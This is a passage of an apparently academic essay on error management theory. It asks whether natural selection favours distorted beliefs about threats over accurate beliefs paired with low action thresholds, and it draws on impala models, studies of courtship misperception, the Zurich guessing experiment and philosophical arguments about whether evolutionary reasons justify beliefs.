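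Under this reply, unequal costs alone no longer predict distorted beliefs, and anyone who proposes such a belief has to identify a constraint that applies to that kind of judgment. The theory's focus on evolved mechanisms doesn't favor distorted beliefs either, because a low threshold can also be an evolved mechanism. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if an inflated credence and a low threshold lead to the same behavior at the same biological cost, selection won't favor the inflated credence.

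Later in the article, Johnson and colleagues depart from their own distinction by using "bias" to mean "any distortion of reality". They then argue that the two kinds of error have almost never been equally costly over evolutionary time, so error-management biases should be the norm among animals. Unequal costs are a good reason to expect widespread behavioral biases, but widespread distortions of belief would also require widespread constraints.

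In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) accepted that a cognitive bias can be optimal, but found recent evolutionary explanations "still lacking in crucial regards". They wanted researchers to study how the mechanisms that control behavior evolve and what constraints they impose. They also warned that evidence would be hard to collect, because a cognitive bias is part of an individual's subjective experience, which others cannot observe directly.

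## When can a distorted belief do better than an accurate one?

An impala that judges danger accurately and flees at the right threshold gains nothing by exaggerating the danger. The best case for a biased belief therefore starts with an animal that cannot do both, perhaps because of the constraints that Johnson and colleagues propose.

### Obstacles to accuracy

Selection can fit an inherited bias to costs that an individual animal may lack the information to measure. An impala that runs from a noise rarely finds out what made it, so it cannot count its false alarms, and it cannot survive enough lion attacks to learn their average cost. Johnson and colleagues add that people may not notice their errors, let alone the later effects on their survival and reproduction.

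Even an animal that had the figures would have to combine them, which takes effort and introduces new mistakes. McKay and Dennett quote an example that Dennett published in 1987, about an animal that has to judge which rivals it can beat in a fight. The rivals it could just beat are hard to tell from those it couldn't, and a lucky blow or a bad day can change the result. The animal may do better to believe it can't beat any of the doubtful ones, even though some of those beliefs are false.

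Johnson and colleagues also suggest that a distorted belief could be less biologically demanding and faster than an accurate one, though these are possibilities rather than measured results. Like a distorted belief, an inherited low threshold for fleeing would spare the impala from having to calculate anything or learn how harmful each kind of mistake is. Running at any noise above a certain loudness is also about as quick as a rule can be. Missing information, mental effort and lack of time explain why an animal would inherit a fixed setting, but not why that setting should be in its beliefs.

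The remaining constraints do more to favor a distorted belief, because they concern the traits that already existed when the bias evolved. A bias may evolve more easily if it can use existing mental machinery. McKay and Dennett discuss a theory, developed by Dominic Johnson, Jesse Bering and others, that belief in watchful, punishing gods kept people from cheating when others might have caught them. An accurate belief about the chance of being caught, together with a cautious policy, would have had the same effect more simply. But if people already tended to believe in unseen agents for other reasons, that tendency could have come to discourage cheating without any new machinery having to evolve.

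Evolution can also get stuck on a design that is not the best one possible. Biologists picture possible designs as a landscape in which the more successful ones stand higher. A population climbs by small improvements, so it may stop on a minor peak if every path to a higher one first leads down.

The impala that multiplies the odds of a lion by 99 and flees at a threshold of 50% already has the lowest possible loss, 324,000 calories over 10,000 noises. A mutation that only corrected its credence would raise the loss to 904,000 calories, and so would one that only lowered its threshold to 1%. Selection would remove either mutation if it arose alone, even if an accurate credence with an adjustable threshold would serve the impala better in the long run.

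### A threshold that cannot move

Suppose an impala's threshold for running is fixed at 50%. Running still burns 100 calories and an attack still means a loss of 10,000, so it should run at any risk above 1%. If its credences are accurate, it will stand still at a 40% risk, accepting an expected loss of 4,000 calories to save 100.

Multiplying the odds by 99 solves the problem because it turns a true risk of 1% into a credence of 50%. It also turns a true risk of 5% into a credence of about 84%, so the impala greatly overestimates the risk from lions but runs exactly when it should.

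If the impala instead loses 1,000 calories by running, perhaps because it has to abandon a waterhole in the dry season, the right threshold rises to 10% and the right multiplier falls from 99 to 9. But the impala inherited a multiplier of 99, so it still runs when the risk is 1%. When the true risk is 5%, it loses 1,000 calories to avoid an expected loss of 500.

The table gives the losses over the same 10,000 noises, 100 of which come from lions.

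| Impala | Calories lost if running costs 100 | Calories lost if running costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate credence, threshold adjusts to the costs | 324,000 | 759,000 |
| Odds multiplied by 99, threshold stuck at 50% | 324,000 | 1,813,000 |
| Accurate credence, threshold stuck at 50% | 904,000 | 917,000 |
| Never runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The distortion cuts the stuck impala's overall losses by almost two-thirds when the loss from running is small, but nearly doubles them when that loss is large. In the second case, the impala would do better to ignore lions altogether.

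The distortion can still help if the harm from each mistake changes somewhat. With these numbers, it helps a stuck impala until running burns about 450 calories. A change in how common lions are doesn't matter either, because the impala multiplies whatever odds the evidence supports. But the impala cannot use information about how harmful each mistake is to change its behavior.

Even when a credence affects only one decision, distorting it helps only if the animal cannot change its threshold for acting, and if false alarms and missed threats stay about as harmful as they were when the distortion formed. An animal that can change its threshold does just as well as one with a distorted credence while those harms stay the same, and better when they change.

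Marshall and colleagues hold that cognitive biases can be optimal but outcome biases are suboptimal. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, defines an outcome bias as a pattern of decisions that apparently departs from rational choice, whatever the psychology behind it. The impala that multiplies its odds by 99 always has a cognitive bias. If running uses 100 calories, it has no outcome bias, because no other policy would lose less. If running uses 1,000 calories, it has an outcome bias too, although its psychology is the same.

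Some evidence suggests that many real animals are not stuck in this way. Johnson and colleagues report that small birds take more risks while foraging as the end of the day approaches, because they need enough energy to survive the night. This does not show whether the birds change their thresholds or their credences, but they do respond when the consequences of their errors change, which a fixed distortion would not allow.

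People may be more flexible still. Fox (2024) contrasts inherited biases, which reflect the costs our ancestors faced, with an inherited ability to learn biases. Someone with this ability would demand more or less evidence of a danger depending on how costly each error now seems, based on experience and what they have learned from others. A standard of evidence that changes in this way serves as an adjustable threshold, so a fixed distortion would add little.

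Johnson and colleagues expect the probabilities and costs of errors to be very different now than in the past. They warn that biases which develop reliably in many different environments can produce damaging behavior more or less regardless of its consequences today.

### Models in which errors pay

Johnson and colleagues also support their case with several mathematical models in which animals do well by making frequent errors. In 1992, Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein, later one of Johnson's co-authors, modeled foraging animals that judge the risk of predators imperfectly. Animals that overestimated the risk died less often than animals that underestimated it or had no bias. They also fed less well, but within what Bouskila and Blumstein called a "zone of tolerance", feeding less well did less harm than the predators would have.

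According to the review, the bias evolves in this model when animals make large errors in estimating the risk. Overestimators therefore compete with animals whose estimates may be right on average but are often far off. An animal that makes such large errors benefits from leaving a margin for error, much as a body that can't control a fever precisely may benefit from aiming to one side of the ideal temperature. Nothing in the model supports exaggerating a risk that one can estimate well.

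Johnson and colleagues cite Peter Abrams's 1994 article "Should prey overestimate the risk of predation?" for the point that the size and direction of the best bias depend on the circumstances.

Some circumstances favor too little fear. Fawcett and colleagues describe an animal that must survive a number of days before it can reproduce, in a place where predators may be common or rare. If predator numbers change independently from day to day, the animal should choose the behavior that gives it the best average chance of surviving a day. If predators stay common or stay rare for the whole period, it should behave as though they were rare. When they are common, it will almost certainly die whatever it does, so its behavior matters only when they are rare.

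The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an animal must survive 100 days and that predators are common half the time. When predators are common, a cautious animal has a 95% chance of surviving each day and a bold one has a 90% chance. When predators are rare, the bold animal's chance is 99.5% because it eats more, and the cautious animal's is 99%. Averaged over both conditions, the cautious animal has a 97% chance of surviving a given day, against 94.75% for the bold one. If conditions change at random every day, the cautious animal is about ten times as likely to survive all 100 days. But if the two conditions are equally likely and whichever occurs lasts all 100 days, the bold animal survives 30% of the time and the cautious one 19%.

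In both cases a predator kills the animal and a missed meal does not, so the difference in harm between the two errors cannot by itself determine which bias is better. Fawcett and colleagues describe a similar reversal over many generations. When few offspring leave their birthplace, selection favors behavior that looks pessimistic, because a local disaster could wipe out a family line. When more offspring leave and good conditions tend to last, selection favors behavior that looks optimistic. The researchers make no assumptions about what the animals believe.

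Foster and Kokko's model of superstition is about behavior too. An animal hears a noise that may be connected to a predator and decides whether to hide. Hiding wastes time, but failing to hide may be fatal. As Johnson and colleagues summarize the result, selection favors responding to many meaningless noises so long as an occasional correct response brings a large benefit. This happens when the association between the noise and the danger is moderate. Johnson and colleagues point out that a model without beliefs applies to any organism, including bacteria. Because the result also holds for organisms that have no beliefs, it cannot show that an animal needs false ones.

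Johnson and Fowler's model of overconfidence is closer to being about belief, because its competitors misjudge their own strength. They decide whether to fight over a resource without knowing exactly how strong their rivals are. Overconfidence evolves when there is enough uncertainty and the resource is worth enough compared with the harm from a fight. The resource must be worth more than 1.5 times that harm in one version of the model, and more than 0.7 times in another.

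In Johnson and colleagues' model, an overconfident competitor chooses as well as a fully informed one that adds a risk premium, and it needs much less information. They count this as an advantage, and it is a real argument for a distorted belief, since information is often hard to get. But the distortion replaces an adjustment that a better-informed competitor would make explicitly. A competitor that overrates its own strength also underrates the danger from its rival, so the model doesn't support exaggerating threats.

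Johnson and colleagues add that neuroscience research suggests many biases really are cognitive. But the two papers they cite are about unrealistic optimism, and a mind that falls short of Bayesian reasoning could underestimate threats as easily as overestimate them.

### Beliefs that are useful in themselves

All these arguments treat a belief as useful because of the choice it leads to. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett asked whether a false belief could be adaptive in a way that no cautious action policy could reproduce. They required the belief to be systematically useful, which rules out lucky accidents such as missing a doomed flight after getting the departure time wrong. The belief itself also had to be useful, rather than a harmful by-product of a useful system.

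This last condition excludes most false alarms. Nobody is better off when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast, even if it was set sensibly. McKay and Dennett remark that if someone sold a detector that caught every fire and never gave a false alarm, "that would be the one to purchase". Similarly, a system that produces many false beliefs about snakes may be worth having even though each false belief is a disadvantage.

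McKay and Dennett also doubt that a systematic distortion can last. They imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast every night to give its owner extra time. Once the owner works this out, he will subtract the ten minutes. The nervous system adjusts in a similar way. People who wear lenses that invert or distort their vision blunder about at first but move almost normally within a few days. A distortion can last only if the system receiving it has little memory of where the information came from or little ability to revise its trust in that source. An impala that could learn that most of its alarms were false would gradually stop treating them as near certainties.

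They use these conditions to reject several candidates. Delusions may comfort people without helping them to survive or have children. A patient who recovers after taking a sugar pill benefits from a false belief, but the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's explanation makes this benefit a by-product. On his account, the body evolved to hold back a resource-intensive immune response until there were signs of safety, and a sham treatment imitates those signs.

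Religious belief is harder to judge. In one experiment, students cheated less on a computer task after someone casually told them that a ghost had recently appeared in the room. The experimenters did not record whether the students believed in ghosts, so McKay and Dennett suggest that an automatic, belief-like reaction may explain the result just as well as belief.

Positive illusions are the only remaining candidates for distorted beliefs that do better than accurate ones. These are unrealistically favorable beliefs about oneself, one's control over events or one's future. McKay and Dennett extend the idea to loved ones, citing a finding that 95% of people rate their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. They suggest that such beliefs help couples stay together and care for their children.

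A distorted belief may help people live longer. In a 1994 study, Reed and colleagues followed gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, when there was little effective treatment. Two-thirds had died by the end of the study. The men who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. The study was observational, so some men may have accepted death because they sensed a decline that these measures missed. If being less accepting of death did prolong life, it probably did so by reducing stress rather than by changing a decision, in which case an accurate belief with a lower threshold for acting could not have had the same effect.

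These illusions make a threat look smaller than it is. If hopeful beliefs help by calming the body's response to stress, we would expect exaggerated fears to do harm. McKay and Dennett note that repeated or lasting activation of that response may damage health. The best-supported case of a false belief that is useful in itself therefore suggests that overestimating danger is not useful in the same way.

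Haselton and Buss thought this left out too much. In their reply, *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009), they argued that many of the biases their theory describes probably do involve false beliefs. They returned to the man who overestimates a woman's interest. His false belief could give him a motive to court her and help him overcome his fear of rejection. Sometimes it could even lead a woman who was not interested at first to become interested.

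This is a better argument than simply pointing out that one error is worse than the other, because it identifies something an inflated belief can do that a low threshold for acting might not. A man may know that a 5% chance is worth taking and still be too nervous to speak to a woman. If he can't lower his threshold, overestimating his chances can get him to approach her. If his confidence then wins her over, the belief has helped to make itself true, whereas an accurate estimate of his initial chances might not have led to the same success.

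Only part of this carries over to threats. Believing that a lion is nearby does not make one appear, and a fear of human enemies that provoked them to attack would be disastrous. An exaggerated fear could still motivate people, for example by keeping awake a sentry who would doze off if she knew how unlikely an attack was. But it would help her only because she could not make herself act on a small probability, and a reliable rota or a second sentry might solve that problem without deceiving anyone.

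## Do people in fact hold inflated beliefs about threats?

An inflated belief about danger could have helped our ancestors if they were unable to form or use an accurate one. Only experiments can show whether people hold such beliefs. A useful experiment has to measure what people believe, not just what they choose, and compare those beliefs with some standard of accuracy. The best-known research on error management theory does measure beliefs, but much of it is about courtship, where the supposed error is often being too hopeful rather than too fearful.

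### Courtship

In their first study, Haselton and Buss compared women's opinions of men with men's opinions of other men. Their second, with 289 undergraduates, added people's reports about themselves. Students imagined someone they had been out with a few times and rated how strongly each of 15 acts by that person, such as holding hands or buying expensive jewelry, would indicate an interest in sex and in a committed relationship. They also rated what they would want if they did the same things themselves, again on a scale from −3 to +3. Women's ratings of men's interest in commitment averaged 1.21, while men's ratings of their own averaged 1.65. Men's ratings of women's sexual interest averaged 1.02, while women's ratings of their own averaged 0.13.

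These gaps could arise because people misdescribe themselves. A woman might understate her own sexual interest to protect her reputation and overstate other women's because they are rivals. Haselton and Buss reasoned that women's actual interest should lie between the two ratings, so men probably overestimate it if they rate it higher than both. In another part of the study, men rated women's sexual interest at 0.12, higher than women rated other women (−0.34) or themselves (−1.69). Women also rated men's commitment lower than men rated their own or other men's.

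This is evidence about belief, and it improves on the first study, but its measure of women's actual interest is imprecise. Women's ratings of themselves and of other women differ by 1.35 points, about three times the gap between men's ratings and women's ratings of other women. If women's actual interest is that uncertain, we can't say precisely how large men's error is.

McKay and Efferson nevertheless regard research of this kind as better evidence of a cognitive bias than a man's habit of approaching many women. They cite a 1982 experiment by Antonia Abbey in which hidden observers watched a man and a woman who had just met. Male observers saw more sexual intent in the woman than female observers did. Both groups had watched the same conversation, so it seems they could not both have judged it correctly. But McKay and Efferson caution that men and women may have had different experiences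 before the experiment, and each group's opinion might be reasonable given what it had seen.

Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' sexual interest, since they had no opportunity to miss. The 59 men with suitable sisters rated them lower than other women, at −1.03 against 0.02. But women rated their brothers lower than other men by an even wider margin, at −0.50 against 1.37. Haselton and Buss had made no prediction about brothers. Perhaps people of both sexes are reluctant to think of a sibling as interested in sex, which would explain the results for sisters without any evolved correction.

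Later researchers have often found the same difference between men and women. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (Obrecht and Agrillo, 2026), a review of 63 publications, reports replications in several countries, including Norway and Japan. It also lists exceptions, such as men in long-term relationships, who tend to underestimate their partners' interest. Participants in the reviewed studies were about 23 years old on average, and Obrecht and Agrillo knew of no attempt to replicate the effect in people over 40.

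The largest test described here raises doubts about the evolutionary explanation. In *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019) ran speed-dating sessions for 1,226 heterosexual psychology students who were not in committed relationships. After each three-minute conversation, both students rated, from 1 to 7, their own sexual interest and how interested they thought the other person was. The researchers could then compare students' guesses with their partners' reported interest across 3,850 conversations.

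After adjusting for age and the partner's reported interest, men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did. The gap shrank to 0.03 points when the researchers also adjusted for the students' own interest, self-rated attractiveness, and openness to casual sex. A student's own interest predicted their guess far better than the partner's interest did. Lee and colleagues suggest that men were more interested in the women they met and projected this interest onto them, but do not claim to know the psychological process.

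The study weakens the case that natural selection gave men a special tendency to overestimate women's interest, but it does not show that men judge that interest accurately, since projection is also a cognitive bias. A defender of error management theory could reply that selection produced the useful error through projection, because a man has little to gain by approaching a woman who does not interest him. But people would give the same answers if they projected their interest for some unrelated reason.

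Some researchers doubt that there is an error to explain. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, described research that found no evidence of male overestimation. According to Dolan, the findings suggested that flawed methods might explain earlier results and that both sexes are fairly accurate.

If men overestimate women's interest, they are exaggerating an opportunity rather than a threat. Women's skepticism about men's commitment is closer to an exaggerated threat, because the danger is that a man will leave. Obrecht and Agrillo mention research that found this skepticism in young, fertile women but not in women past menopause. The difference fits the theory, since an older woman no longer risks having to raise a new child alone, but it also fits the simpler explanation that older women have known more men and judge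 them better.

### Warnings and approaching sounds

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argued in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* that ignoring a true warning was usually worse for our ancestors than heeding a false one, but that no such rule held for news of an opportunity. They therefore expected people to believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits.

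To test this, they took ten facts and worded each as either a hazard or a benefit. One version might give the percentage of people who are harmed by doing something, and the other the remaining percentage who get the benefit without harm. Each participant saw only one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. Among 202 American volunteers, the average rating was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits. In a repeat of the study with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. No single statement accounted for the difference in either study.

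The ratings measure belief, and nobody gained or lost anything by giving a particular answer. The researchers also cite earlier German experiments by Benjamin Hilbig, who found that people believed negatively worded statements more often. Together these results are fairly good evidence that wording a claim as a warning makes it more believable.

These findings are much weaker evidence that people exaggerate danger. Since the two versions of each statement described the same fact, people who believed one more than the other were being inconsistent, but that does not show which rating was wrong. The statements were based on facts, so the higher ratings for hazards were, if anything, closer to the truth. People may have been too skeptical about benefits. They may also have had good reason to trust warnings more, if they thought that people who advertise a benefit often have something to sell.

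Fessler and colleagues found that people who saw the world as dangerous had a slightly larger gap between their ratings of hazards and benefits. They acknowledge that the causation could run in either direction, because someone who readily believes warnings may come to see the world as dangerous.

They also examined which beliefs spread. Student coders judged 220 popular urban legends to contain a hazard about three times as often as a benefit. For 219 supernatural beliefs from a sample of 60 cultures, the ratio was about one and a half to one. These results show that frightening stories are common, but people may repeat a story because it is memorable, without believing it. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of belief from the general tendency of bad news to attract attention.

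Haselton and Nettle's example of an approaching object involves a more physical threat. Error management theorists cite the psychologist John Neuhoff's work as evidence that listeners expect such an object to arrive sooner than it does. If consistent, this error would plausibly be a cognitive bias, because hearing is fast and leaves a listener little time to work out a separate safety margin.

However, a listener may signal early only because she is used to leaving time to get out of the way. A reward for accuracy that falls equally for early and late answers would give her no reason to leave that margin. Even a clear result would concern a rapid judgment about a nearby object, and people might be much better at correcting an estimate they had weeks to think about.

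### A game with unequal losses

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate two influences on choice: the loss a person now faces from each kind of error, and an inherited bias left over from the losses our ancestors faced.

A guessing game at the University of Zurich had 670 participants. In each round, a participant acting as monitor rolled a die out of sight. The state was red on a 1 or 2 and blue otherwise, so red had a probability of one in three. The other participants, usually 34, then guessed the state one at a time. Before guessing, each saw a private signal that matched the true state 60% of the time. Each session had five rounds, and across all sessions there were 3,365 guesses in 100 sequences.

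In one version, the two errors were equally bad. Participants started with 8 Swiss francs, gained 3 for a correct guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. In the other version, participants gained or lost 6 francs when the state was red. Missing red therefore left a participant 12 francs worse off than guessing correctly, while a false alarm about red left her 6 francs worse off, a cost asymmetry of 2.

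Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when the two errors were equally bad. When missing red was twice as bad, they guessed it more than three times as often, 58.8% of the time.

The threshold rule predicts a jump of about this size. A participant who combines her signal correctly with the one-in-three chance of red should be about 43% confident of red after a red signal and 25% confident after a blue one. When the errors are equally bad, her threshold is 50%, so she should guess blue whatever she sees. When missing red is twice as bad, her threshold is 33%, so she should guess red after a red signal and blue after a blue one. Red signals appear about 47% of the time on average, so the best rate of red guesses for someone guessing alone with accurate beliefs rises from zero to about 47%.

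The actual rate rose by 42 percentage points, but participants guessed red more often than this ideal player in both versions. They might have overestimated the chance of red. A participant who forgot that red was the rarer state and relied only on her signal would have a credence of 60% in red after a red signal. Participants might instead have judged the chances correctly but especially dreaded losing 6 of their 8 francs. If a participant felt that missing red was more than three times as bad as a false alarm, she would guess red after either signal. Some may have copied other players or guessed carelessly, and the dice may have produced more red states than expected. The researchers did not ask for credences, so we cannot tell from the guesses alone which of these explanations are correct.

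To test for a proposed inherited tendency to detect hidden agents too readily, the researchers changed the wording of the game for some participants. According to this proposal, overlooking a hidden enemy was so dangerous for our ancestors that people now suspect unseen agents even when events are due to chance. The normal instructions described a participant's income as rising or falling. The altered instructions referred to an unnamed "we" who, when the state was red, would reward her for a correct guess or punish her for a wrong one, but kept the neutral wording for the blue state. If the new wording activated the bias, participants should have guessed red more often, even though the money at stake was the same.

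The wording had no detectable effect. In principle, the game could have revealed even a moderate distortion. When the errors were equally bad, a participant with otherwise accurate beliefs would have switched to red after a red signal if the wording raised the odds she assigned to red by more than a third. But Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have failed to activate a bias that people do have, or may have activated it too weakly to measure. Reading a sentence about rewards on a computer screen is not much like facing an enemy. They cite another recent study that also found no evidence for this bias, but neither result rules it out.

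The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people respond to present losses, but only weak evidence about whether they have inherited distortions. The researchers did not preregister their predictions because, they say, they collected the data before preregistration became common. That omission matters little here because the losses had such a large effect.

Some participants could also see how earlier players had guessed. When the errors were equally bad, seeing those guesses made little difference, because nearly everyone guessed blue anyway. When missing red was twice as bad, the average number of red guesses again changed little, but the sequences differed more from one another. Some settled mostly on red and others on blue, depending partly on the first few guesses. A group can therefore settle on a false alarm even if no member's thinking is distorted, as long as each member reasonably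 treats the others' choices as evidence.

### How strong a bias would have to be

The experiment accompanied a mathematical model of how beliefs change. People in the model receive signals about whether the world is dangerous, and they believe each signal is correct with probability s. A cognitive bias they don't know they have makes them see more signs of danger than are really there. When there is no danger, an unbiased person sees a false sign of danger with probability 1 − s, while a biased person sees one with probability 1 − s + b, where b is the strength of the bias.

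A person's credence in danger, p, rises on average if she sees signs of danger more often than she expected to. She expects them more often if she already thinks danger is likely. Working this out, her next signal will on average raise her credence in a danger that does not exist only if

p < b / (2s − 1)

Suppose she thinks that signals are right 60% of the time. If the bias adds 5 percentage points to her rate of false signs, the next signal raises her credence on average only when her credence is below 25%. If the bias adds 10 points, the limit is 50%. If it adds 20 points or more, her credence rises on average wherever it starts. If she instead thinks that signals are right 90% of the time, a bias of 10 points raises her credence on average only when it is below 12.5%, so reliable evidence considerably limits the effect of the bias.

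Efferson and colleagues conclude that beliefs drift consistently away from the truth only if the bias is strong. But this condition describes the average effect of one signal, and a somewhat weaker bias can mislead someone who learns alone from a very long series of signals. If more than half of them indicate danger, she will eventually become almost certain of it. When she thinks the signals are 60% reliable, a bias of just over 10 percentage points is enough. That is still a large distortion, because she must see more false signals than true ones.

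The effect of a weak bias is clearest when a person's credence is low. If there is no danger and she already thinks danger very unlikely, even a slight bias will on average raise her next estimate. Efferson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for biases where people start out nearly right. For the same reason, a modest bias could matter for rare threats, for which an accurate credence is usually low, even if it would hardly affect a judgment about something common.

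The researchers also simulated sequences of 201 people who could see one another's choices. They focused on cases with no danger, although everyone began by thinking there was a one-in-three chance of it. The simulated people consistently became more confident that there was danger only when they had a strong cognitive bias. But when missing a danger did more harm than a false alarm, most of them could choose the cautious action even while they thought danger was unlikely.

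### What a decisive test needs

For McKay and Efferson, a test is decisive only if accurate and distorted beliefs lead to different choices. The Zurich game shows how researchers could meet this requirement. The table compares three imaginary participants, each of whom makes the best choice given her beliefs and her feelings about the losses. "Unequal errors" means that missing red loses twice as much money as a false alarm.

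| Participant | Credence in red after a blue signal | Credence in red after a red signal | Guesses with equal errors (blue signal, red signal) | Guesses with unequal errors (blue signal, red signal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 25% | 43% | Blue, blue | Blue, red |
| Accurate beliefs, but feels that the larger loss is four times as bad | 25% | 43% | Blue, blue | Red, red |
| Doubles the odds of red | 40% | 60% | Blue, red | Red, red |

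The second and third participants make the same guesses only when the errors are unequal. When the errors are equal, the third participant guesses red after a red signal, which loses money on average, and the second does not.

Researchers could also ask participants for their credences directly. Someone who expects to be blamed for missing a danger may report a higher probability than she believes, so researchers would need to reward accuracy in a way that made honest answers the best strategy. Participants would state their credence and make their guess separately, first with equal losses for both kinds of error and then with a larger loss for missing the threat. If only their guesses changed, they would have lowered their threshold for acting. If their stated credences also rose on the same evidence, the larger loss would have distorted their beliefs, or at least their reports of them.

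An inherited bias might raise credences even when the losses are equal, so detecting it requires a further comparison. Efferson and colleagues describe two such comparisons. Researchers can present situations in which the available information is equally valuable but only one matches the conditions that supposedly produced the bias. They can also change a detail that doesn't affect the payoffs, as Efferson and colleagues did with the wording about rewards and punishments. For example, participants might see identical records for a picture of a snake and a picture of a flower, then estimate how often each is followed by the same small loss. An inflated estimate for the snake alone would suggest a bias about snakes rather than a general dislike of losses, though participants' earlier knowledge of snakes could still influence the estimate.

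McKay and Efferson suggest a similar improvement to research on streaks. Researchers could alternate between two coins, one that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails. If each coin lands on its usual side 80% of the time, the result repeats on only 32% of tosses. Someone who always bets on a repeat will lose more often than she wins. If she keeps betting that way when correct bets earn money, she probably has a false belief about streaks.

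To test beliefs about hidden agents, Efferson and colleagues propose using real people instead of relying on wording. Some participants would guess outcomes that another participant had secretly chosen in a way that imitated chance, while others would guess outcomes produced by chance. The probabilities and payments would be the same in both cases, so any difference in the guesses would come from the presence of another person.

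## Does an evolutionary reason for a belief justify the person who holds it?

Experiments have not settled whether people inherit exaggerated beliefs about threats. Even if they do, and these beliefs helped their ancestors survive, a defender of an exaggerated belief about biological risk would still have to show that someone who holds it today is justified. In *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue that an evolutionary explanation cannot show this.

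### Whose reason is it?

Their argument begins with what it takes to be rational, mainly in the epistemic sense of forming beliefs in a way that tracks the truth. Following the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, they hold that only a creature with intentions can be rational or irrational. A calculator that gives correct answers is not rational, and neither is a falling rock that obeys the law of gravity.

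Natural selection has no intentions, but it produces designs that look planned. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years. Because 17 is a prime number, a predator with a five-year life cycle coincides with them only once in 85 years, whereas it would coincide with them every time if they emerged every 15 years. Daniel Dennett calls a good reason like this, which no cicada knows, a "free-floating" rationale. Boudry and colleagues add that we don't credit cicadas with discovering prime numbers, or congratulate people on their sophisticated immune systems.

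A response can fit error management theory because the person compared the harms of each error herself, or only because natural selection favored it. A driver who fastens her seatbelt without expecting a crash has made that comparison, so the reason is her own. A feverish patient does no such reasoning, even though the difference in harm between the two errors helps explain her fever.

Superstition is a harder case because it involves a belief. Perhaps people readily see causal connections because overlooking a real one used to do more harm than imagining a false one. This would help explain why a man believes that black cats bring bad luck, but it would give him no evidence that they do. Boudry and colleagues conclude that his belief can be adaptive and still irrational.

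They use the term "locus shift" for the mistake of treating an evolutionary reason for a belief as the believer's own reason. People who defend an exaggerated risk estimate make this mistake when they infer from a bias being adaptive that assessors do well to have it. An assessor would have the reason herself only if she weighed the probabilities and losses, and she could then choose her precautions without exaggerating anything.

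Boudry and colleagues regard some automatic behavior as neither rational nor irrational, and don't ask for a justification of it. One example is a baseball fielder who catches a ball by watching it and adjusting his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Most fielders don't know they do this, and they are poor at predicting where a ball will land if they have to stand still. A hiker who jumps at the sight of a stick before she has time to think could also be neither rational nor irrational. But somebody who writes down the probability of an epidemic has had time to think, and can reasonably be asked for evidence.

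Some philosophers would object that a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it cannot say why. On Alvin Goldman's reliabilist theory, roughly, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. But this does not help the defense. A person who believed there was a lion at each of the impala's alarms would be wrong about 95% of the time, so a reliabilist would have no reason to call the belief justified.

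### Old conditions and other beneficiaries

Even if the same calculation could apply to both natural selection and a person, it might give different results for each. One reason is mismatch, meaning that the dangers and losses that shaped an inherited bias may have changed. Boudry and colleagues mention that people fear spiders disproportionately but are careless around cars and electrical sockets, which are far more dangerous.

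A mismatch between past and present conditions can make an inherited habit harmful, and it also makes the habit a weaker justification for belief. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) describes a toad that learns from one bad experience to avoid a noxious millipede, yet keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. The toad's way of choosing food usually works, but Stich argues that such a strategy can still be irrational outside the conditions in which it evolved. He admits that people may not know what would count as rational for a toad, but he thinks humans make the same kind of mistake when they apply old habits of inference to questions such as what causes cancer.

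An old bias might happen to suit modern conditions, but showing this would require examining the probabilities and losses people face now. Any justification would come from those findings, not from the bias's evolutionary history.

The answers also differ because natural selection favors traits that spread genes, whether or not they benefit the individual. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a honeybee that dies when it stings an intruder. The sting can help the hive, whose members share many of the bee's genes. An exaggerated fear could similarly have spread because frightened parents raised more surviving children, even if the fear made the parents miserable. So even if a belief is adaptive, it may not be good for the person who holds it.

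### Rationality as fit to an environment

Defenders of evolved reasoning think this sets the wrong standard. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge a mental shortcut by how well it suits the environment where people use it. In one of their studies, Americans were better than Germans at judging which of two German cities was larger. The Americans had often heard of only one of the two and could choose that one, which was usually larger, while the Germans recognized too many cities for this to work.

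Haselton and Nettle present error management theory alongside this research. Gigerenzer found that less information is sometimes better, and they add the principle that sometimes "biased is better". They describe many biases as features of a mind well designed for "fitness maximization, not truth preservation".

Error management theory is a good reply to the claim that human errors show the mind is badly designed, but it doesn't justify the errors themselves. Haselton and Nettle describe superstitions and illusions of control as "strictly speaking irrational", although they consider them healthy responses to uncertainty. If a mental process did not evolve to preserve truth, we have reason to check its results before using them as risk estimates. Defining a rational strategy as one that natural selection favors doesn't justify the errors either. Stich points out that this would make evolved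 reasoning rational by definition, without answering the psychologists who say that people break the rules of logic and probability.

Boudry and colleagues accept other defenses of human reasoning. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most participants thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But Gigerenzer pointed out that "probable" can also mean "plausible", and that participants could reasonably assume the description of Linda mattered. When researchers reworded the problem in terms of frequencies, people made this error less often.

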